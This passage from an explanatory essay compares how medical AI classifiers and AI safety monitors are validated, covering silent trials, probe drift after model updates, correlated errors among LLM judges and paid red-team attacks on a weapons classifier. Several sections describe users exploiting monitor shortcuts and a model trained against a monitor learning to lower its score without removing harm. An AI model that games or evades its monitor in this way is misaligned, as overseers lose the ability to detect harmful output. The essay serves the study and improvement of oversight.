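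An ordinary external test might have missed this fault, because a careful tester converts outside images to the format the classifier expects. A silent trial instead gets its inputs from the software that will supply them in practice. A guard model could fail in a similar way if it was trained on plain text but a product sent it messages with hidden formatting or the product's own instructions attached.

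### A silent trial still needs the right label

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For five and a half months, the hospitals' software stored a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing it to staff. The researchers calculated the AUC each week to check for drift, a gradual change in performance, and found none.

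They then labelled the same 198,494 visits under three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health statistics. Sepsis was rarest under the first definition, at 1.2% of visits. Similarly, when an AI company rewrites its policy on harmful content, the figures for its classifier can rise or fall even if the classifier stays the same.

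The 0.89 also reflects a pooling effect like the one in Zech and colleagues' two-hospital data. The emergency department sent patients home after two-thirds of the visits, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. The patients it admitted accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, and the AUC among them was 0.75. Part of the overall figure therefore comes from separating very sick people from those well enough to go home, which doctors can already do.

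Hospitals have no agreed method for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies and found that most reported AUC and similar measures, while far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical judgement made on the spot. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent evaluations in hospital programmes for predicting patient deterioration lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project is writing guidance.

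For a rare harm, the number of positive cases matters more than the number of months. Dutta and colleagues had 5,832 cases under the research definition. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, a developer would need about 58 million messages to collect as many positive cases.

### Repeating the test in every place

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals rely too much on a single external test. Researchers tend to choose outside data because it is available, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a model will do at a different hospital, or at the same one two years later. The argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as the times at which nurses take measurements. The paper adds that if a model that predicts readmissions did equally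 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it silently, adjust it with the data collected and repeat the test at intervals. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give similar reasons in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*: patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

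The thresholds in Wong and colleagues' study support local testing. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

But local tests can't replace external ones. A network that relies on recognising chest drains will pass its own hospital's tests every year, and adjusting a model with local data may strengthen a shortcut that works locally. Small hospitals, like small AI products, may also have too few positive cases for a useful estimate. Data from elsewhere can supply more cases and may reveal a shortcut that local data can't.

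After launch, a classifier can also change the labels used to test it. The research definition of sepsis requires that doctors order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived and found no significant change, so a large effect on the labels is unlikely. When an output monitor stops a response, nobody can see whether the rest would have been harmful. In a silent trial, the model finishes the response, so a reviewer can judge all of it.

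### What to record and when to stop

A developer can adapt the hospital procedure by recording each score and verdict with the threshold, the versions of the classifier and the monitored model, the language and the product. Two people should then label a sample under the written policy without seeing the scores, and a third should settle disagreements. Counts that need no labels can reveal a fault within hours. Labelled samples take longer but measure actual errors. The triggers below are examples a developer could set before launch.

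| Check | Who or what supplies it | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic flagged each day | Automatic count | Far outside its usual range |
| Share of flagged cases that are harmful | Reviewers | Below the level agreed before launch |
| Harmful cases among those passed | Reviewers | Any miss in the gravest category |
| Known harmful texts sent through the live system | Automatic test | Any unexpected pass |
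| New model, input format or threshold | Release records | No retest on the new version |

Chance alone gives a rough idea of how much the daily number of flags usually varies. A system that flags 0.05% of a million exchanges a day will raise about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22 (√500). A day with 700 flags would need an explanation. The cause might be a wave of attacks, a news story or a fault, and reviewers can tell which only by reading the flagged cases.

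A hospital that switches off a poor sepsis alert can go back to relying on its doctors, but a company that switches off a safety classifier may have nothing to replace it. It is usually more sensible for the company to restore the previous version or restrict the model until the classifier works again.

### Looking for harm in what the classifier passed

Labelling only the flagged cases measures the positive predictive value but not how many cases were missed. The Michigan researchers could count 1,709 missed sepsis cases because those patients' records later met the definition of sepsis. A harmful answer that a guard passes usually leaves no such record, so somebody has to search for it among the passed answers.

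A simple random sample of passed messages is a poor way to estimate how many harmful ones a guard misses. If the guard from the earlier calculation screens ten million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 900 and passes 100 along with nearly ten million harmless ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 passed messages chosen at random will probably find no harmful ones. Finding none would establish, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 3 in 10,000 passed messages are harmful. There could still be nearly 3,000 misses, so with 900 caught, the guard's sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

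It is more efficient to divide the passed messages into bands by score and sample the high-scoring ones more heavily. If band h contains N_h messages and reviewers find m_h harmful ones among the n_h they read, then

estimated misses = Σ_h N_h × m_h / n_h.

Suppose that 100,000 passed messages scored just below the threshold, and reviewers find three harmful ones among 5,000 of them. They would estimate 3 × 20 = 60 misses in that group. If they read another 5,000 messages from the remaining 9.85 million and find nothing, the total estimate stays at 60, but the remaining messages could still include thousands of misses.

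That lower band matters most for finding shortcuts. A guard that uses refusals as a sign of safety may give a very low score to a harmful response that begins with an apology, and reviewers who read only borderline cases will never see it. A different kind of detector can help reviewers choose what else to read. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of an activation probe and a separate text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Messages that the probe passes but the text classifier would flag are therefore good candidates for review. The probe and text classifier were trained on much the same data, though, so they may still miss some of the same cases.

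Sending known harmful texts through the live system takes less work. It can catch a broken connection or a format fault like the one in the kidney trial, but it measures sensitivity only to the texts somebody thought to include.

### A month of live traffic at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues ran a silent trial, which they call a shadow deployment, of their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every million exchanges, its first stage, a probe, sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the full system flagged about 500.

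The paper's main text doesn't report how many of those flags were correct, but the flag rate limits how many could have been. If one exchange in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught every one, 100 of the 500 flags would be correct, or 20%. If one in 100,000 was harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct. The flag rate also means that the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a tenth of the rate in the earlier calculation.

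The researchers compared four designs on live traffic and paid people to attack them. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Live traffic flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
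| Two text classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper compares the final system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic, with the 0.38% Anthropic had published for an earlier system. The table gives 0.073% for that earlier design when rebuilt for this study, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Two of the other designs flagged less traffic than the final one. Its main advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much compute as the two text classifiers.

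The live figures also show why public data can't replace a silent trial. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of public chats, the single classifier flagged only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Refusals were therefore lower than expected, but different traffic could have produced many more than expected.

The evidence that the final system resists attack better is weaker than it looks from the number of attempts. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The attack and traffic figures also come from different inputs, so they can't be combined into a positive predictive value.

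### Probes after a model update

Changing the monitored model can break a probe even if the traffic stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and unsafe requests that resemble safe ones. Duan then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes.

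Some of the updates quantized a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The others fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. There were 2,520 comparisons across layers, random seeds and updates.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUC | Fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
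|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, and it seems to leave the activations mostly unchanged. After fine-tuning, probes for private information had large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle private information differently, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

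AUC understates the loss at the low false positive rates that safety classifiers need. For harmful prompts, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell by ten percentage points. In a smaller check of 12 combinations, probes that read the model's responses, as output monitors do, lost more AUC than those that read prompts (0.082 against 0.030).

The 43% figure shouldn't be used to predict results for other systems. Many of the comparisons reuse the same fine-tuned model with a different layer or random seed, so they are far from independent. Both models are also much smaller than those that large companies deploy. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is more reliable because it held in both models and under stricter and looser definitions of a large drop.

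New probes trained on the updated models' activations regained a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updates had moved the information without destroying it. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The old probe h is then applied to Aφ′(x) instead of φ′(x), where φ′(x) is the new model's activation for prompt x. In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUC, but average recovery was nearly complete for private information and harmful prompts.

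Realignment restores the old probe, including any shortcut it had learned. The test data also came from the same datasets as the training data, so a high AUC after repair is still an internal result. A developer who uses this method should rerun external and editing tests.

Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning run and spot-checking them after quantization. A guard model that reads only text also needs retesting after an update, because it can lose accuracy if the updated model writes differently.

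### Reporting guidelines applied to a safety classifier

Medical researchers have agreed on what a paper about a classifier should disclose. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting guidance for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. It covers the source and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome, and performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the intended use of the test and how it fits into existing work.

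PROBAST+AI is for readers rather than authors. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes it as a way to judge the risk of bias in a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. All three concern the quality of evidence, so a paper can satisfy them and still describe a bad classifier.

Most of the items in the medical guidelines are easy to apply to safety research, though safety researchers are not obliged to follow them. The table applies five of them to the main text of Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

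| Item | Guideline | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and place in the workflow | STARD-AI | Yes: weapons topics, two stages, and when the system stops a response |
| Source and dates of the test data | TRIPOD+AI | Partly: dates and model for live traffic, but not the number of exchanges |
| How researchers decided the correct label | PROBAST+AI | For attacks, a language model graded answers against a rubric; no labels for live traffic |
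| Threshold chosen before the test | STARD-AI | Partly: thresholds set on public chats, but some combinations tuned on test data |
| Error rates with confidence intervals | TRIPOD+AI | No: flag rates and counts of vulnerabilities, without intervals |

The fourth item concerns an experiment that combined pairs of classifiers. The researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set, so the results are probably slightly too good. This is a small fault, because equal weights did almost as well for the best pair and the final system then faced new attacks. The missing labels for live traffic matter more. A company may have good reason to hide details that would help attackers, but publishing the share of its flags that reviewers judged correct would reveal little that attackers could use.

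### Rules on monitoring, audits and incidents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. It has also issued non-binding guidance for AI devices. In December 2024 it explained how manufacturers can get planned changes to an AI device authorised in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass. A draft from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance after sale. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee clinical AI models, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them in practice.

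Authorising a change together with its test would suit activation probes. A developer could state in advance that it will retest the probe after every fine-tuning run, and what result would delay the release.

American rules for large AI developers focus on published plans, audits and serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had also made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors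 by the end of the year.

These requirements apply to safety classifiers mostly indirectly. If a developer's published framework names a classifier as a safeguard, an auditor may check that the classifier exists and works as described. But the obligations summarised here don't include a minimum sensitivity, external tests, silent trials or a sample of passed cases. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing an incident, so a classifier could keep missing most harmful requests in one language without anyone filing a report.

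## How AI monitoring differs from medicine

AI monitors differ from clinical classifiers in how people determine the right answer, who supplies the inputs, how the monitored system reacts and how much experiments cost. Some of these differences make medicine's warnings about high test scores more important for AI, while others make those warnings harder to apply.

### Harm has no biopsy

When a classifier's output differs from a dermatologist's diagnosis of a mole, a pathologist can examine the tissue. No comparable test can settle whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because the answer depends on a written policy and on how people interpret it.

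Biopsies have limits too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025), eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight gave the same diagnosis for 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five did so for 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. But more experts, extra stains or the patient's later history can help settle a doubtful case.

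LLM judges agree far less about some kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges a chatbot's responses to 300 requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring, and to 56 requests involving topics such as violence, crime or self-harm. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, in English and in five translations. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

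α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table gives the range across the six languages.

| Question about the response | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
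| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

On the safety of violent content, alpha was about 0.60 in English, French and Arabic but 0.42 in Telugu. The published French and Farsi figures for advice match throughout, which may be a copying error, but the other four languages show the same pattern.

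The near-zero alphas for the safety of advice overstate how much the judges disagreed. On the English responses, pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 74% of the time, yet alpha was −0.04. If five judges called every response safe and a sixth called every one unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree, or 67%. But two verdicts drawn at random would match 72% of the time, because most verdicts are "safe", so alpha would be 1 − 0.333/0.278 = −0.2. The study had a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give it, and the other judges were more lenient.

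That is a disagreement about policy more than about the text. A more exact policy might settle it, although Alloula and colleagues found that judges mostly keep to the boundary they learned in training. Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

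This difference makes checking labels more important, but it also makes any sensitivity figure calculated from them less informative. Radiologists also disputed many labels in public X-ray collections, though the original reports often showed who was right. A sensitivity of 95% on financial advice means little unless the developer also publishes the policy used to label the examples and explains who or what applied it.

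### Judges that share mistakes

Developers often use one language model, the judge, to label the data on which they test another. If both models make the same mistake, the mistake counts as a success. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example with two imperfect medical tests. The table applies that example's numbers to 1,000 texts, 200 of them harmful. The judge recognises only half of the harmful texts.

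| Text | Judge's label | Flagged by the guard | Passed by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 96 | 4 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 64 | 36 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 80 | 720 |

The guard catches 160 of the 200 harmful texts, a true sensitivity of 80%, but its sensitivity measured against the judge's labels is 96%. The 36 harmful texts that both the guard and the judge miss count as correct. The 64 that only the guard catches count as false alarms, so retraining the guard to remove them would make it miss those texts too.

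In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed dental classifiers that detect inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the labels came from people reading the same images as the product, and 47.9% when they came from independent three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations may have used different patients, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Of the 44 studies reviewed, 34 either took their labels from the image that the classifier read or did not make the source clear. AI developers have no equivalent of the independent scan, so they depend on people applying the written policy.

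Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between two responses in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The average correlation ρ between the judges' errors was 0.60. They estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) ≈ 1.4.

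The judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels, because three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

Other work finds that models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer.

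A more varied panel does somewhat better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the majority vote's accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 67% to 71%. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted labels before relying on a vote.

### Users who look for mistakes

Patients don't search for a classifier's blind spots, but some users of AI systems do. If a monitor relies on a shortcut, a feature that isn't part of the harm, these users can change that feature and keep the harm, because they control the text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes such a case in language models themselves, which had learned to associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects. This misleading association could also be used to get around the models' refusals.

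An external test measures how often a monitor fails on cases that nobody chose for the purpose of defeating it. Suppose a guard catches 98% of harmful prompts from a new source. A user who tries 100 different versions of a request, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

Real attempts aren't independent. A user who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts, while a guard that detects the request in every form may never let it through. An average of 49 alarms would also come before the first success, which gives the company a chance to investigate the account.

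In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared ordinary changes in data with a deliberate search for failures, using 12 foundation models, two older networks and four collections of tissue images. Testing on groups of images unlike the training images lowered the average AUC by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the collection. In a separate test, an algorithm searched for the distortions that hurt each model most. With changes to noise, brightness or compression, the AUC averaged only about 0.4 to 0.6 over a range of strengths. The two tests change different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a good result on the first doesn't guarantee one on the second.

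Adversaries therefore make finding shortcuts more important and passing an external test less reassuring. Evidence about attacks has to come from people trying to break the system, such as those Cunningham and colleagues paid, and even that evidence covers only the attacks those people thought of.

### Models that adapt to the monitor

After a hospital installs a sepsis alert system, doctors may order tests earlier, which changes the records the classifier uses. They may also treat some patients before sepsis develops, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

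Developers can create a more direct kind of feedback by using a monitor's score to train the model it monitors. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful responses in a test and the monitor catches 900. The developer then trains the model to avoid flagged responses, which removes 95% of the harmful responses that the monitor catches and none of those it misses. In the same test, the new model produces 45 harmful responses that the monitor catches and 100 that it misses. The number of harmful responses has fallen by 86%, but the monitor's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 31%.

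The model in this example hasn't learned to evade the monitor, but it might if changing a superficial feature lowers the score more easily than removing the harm does. For instance, a model trained against a guard that scores refusals as safe might just apologise more. Doctors usually respond to an alert by treating the patient, whereas training against a monitor rewards whatever lowers the score.

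LLM judges can pass on their mistakes in the same way. Hossain and colleagues note that developers use judges' verdicts to train other models and sometimes keep only the examples on which several judges agree. If the judges share an error, the new model may learn it, and the same judges will then miss it.

The case for repeated testing is even stronger for AI monitors than for medical AI, because ordinary fine-tuning weakened many of Duan's probes without any pressure to evade them. A developer who trains against one monitor should reserve another monitor and a set of human labels for testing only. AI developers can also run the old and new models on the same prompts, an advantage over hospitals, which can't repeat the same patients' care under last year's practices.

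### Cheap experiments and flawed edits

A developer can have a language model write thousands of matched texts for little money. Altering one detail of a patient's image is much harder. The X-ray generator that Cooke and colleagues used, for example, often enlarged the heart when asked for something else. Safety researchers can therefore run controlled experiments that are rarely practical in medicine.

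An edit may change more than the researcher intended. Earlier studies found that LLM judges favour longer answers, but the longer answers may also have been better. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen responses while keeping their meaning. When judges compared two models' responses, the win rates changed by no more than about 2.5 points for any judge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite advice in ten ways, including one more enthusiastic and one more cautious, to see whether judges kept the same verdict. More cautious financial advice may be safer, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. The model refused to write variations of several violent requests, so the researchers wrote these by hand and ended up with 56 violent requests and 300 requests for advice. Generated test sets can easily be smallest for the most harmful requests, because models may refuse to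 write them.

Edits also test only the differences someone thought of. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) simulated five hospitals by recolouring images of mouth tissue to imitate different stains. On simulated hospitals left out of training, a standard network had an AUC of 0.894 and their own method reached 0.906. On real images of 150 patients from other institutions, the standard network's AUC fell to 0.58 and their method's to 0.50. Hua and Zhou attribute the drop mainly to the higher magnification of those images, which recolouring could not imitate.

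They also checked whether their edits had added a clue about the label. A simple classifier given only colour statistics had an AUC of 0.72 on the original images and 0.69 to 0.77 on the recoloured groups, so the recolouring had added little or no information about the label. A safety researcher could run the same check on edited text with a classifier that uses only word counts. If it separates harmful from harmless text much better after editing than before, the edits have probably added a clue about the label.

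### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

It is reasonable to think that shortcut failures will diminish as models grow. A network trained on data from hundreds of hospitals gains little from a quirk in one hospital's data, and a larger network can learn subtler signs of disease.

Some evidence from pathology supports this. In the test on unfamiliar groups of images, AUC fell by about 0.07 for the better foundation models that Yajnik and colleagues studied, and by up to 0.36 for the older networks and some early foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of 20 foundation models by Kömen and colleagues. None was fully robust to differences between hospitals, but robustness correlated with the amount of training data (correlation 0.69).

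Size alone seems to help only up to a point. Yajnik and colleagues found no further gain in robustness beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, could identify the hospital from the features of all 20 models they tested, with an accuracy of 91% to 100%. For each image, they compared two distances in the model's features:

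margin = (d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T).

Here d_T is the average distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the nearest images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. A negative margin means an image is closer to those from its own hospital than to those of its own tissue type. The median margin was negative for seven of the 20 models. It was −0.44 for the larger version of a model called Hibou and −0.09 for the smaller one. When the researchers made the label correlate with the hospital in the training data, models with higher margins generally lost less accuracy.

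Broad training protects mainly against the kinds of variation it includes. Hua and Zhou compared a network trained on pathology slides with one of the same size trained on ordinary photographs. The pathology network did better under simulated stain changes (0.879 against 0.854) but worse when the magnification changed (0.573 against 0.672), though its magnification results varied widely.

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 models and concludes that the diversity of training data matters more than its volume. One model trained on 1.17 million captioned images did about as well as another trained on 3.1 million whole slides. But on tasks about tissue structure, performance correlated almost equally with the number of patients (0.73) and the variety of tissue (0.74), so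 their effects are hard to separate. Some models also attended to pen marks on the slides, but this didn't distort the results because the marks were equally common in every class.

Foundation models are still vulnerable when the hospital predicts the label. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link between hospital and label grew stronger. Targeted training may help more than increasing model size. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), contrastive fine-tuning made every model tested more robust to differences between hospitals.

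Feng and colleagues found that smaller guard models were generally easier to mislead with refusals in their tests. The table uses further results from Pinneri and Louizos to compare the effects of size and training. It shows how often at least one paraphrase reversed a guard's verdict, averaged over responses that the guard had first scored as unsafe, uncertain and safe. The last two columns show results after consistency training.

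| Guard family | Larger | Smaller | Larger, retrained | Smaller, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 (8B and 1B) | 44.5% | 50.9% | 24.7% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B and 2B) | 27.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9B and 2B) | 29.8% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 6.5% |

The larger guards were slightly steadier, but retraining helped far more. Every retrained small guard was steadier than the larger guard before retraining. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for guards working with unfamiliar formats and policies. Increasing the guard's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters brought only marginal gains, and the training signal seemed to matter more.

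Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more correlated. On a general benchmark, the three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 92% of the time, compared with 66% for five small open models. The average correlation between errors was 0.56 among the leading models and 0.20 among the small ones. Agreement between two strong judges is therefore weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests.
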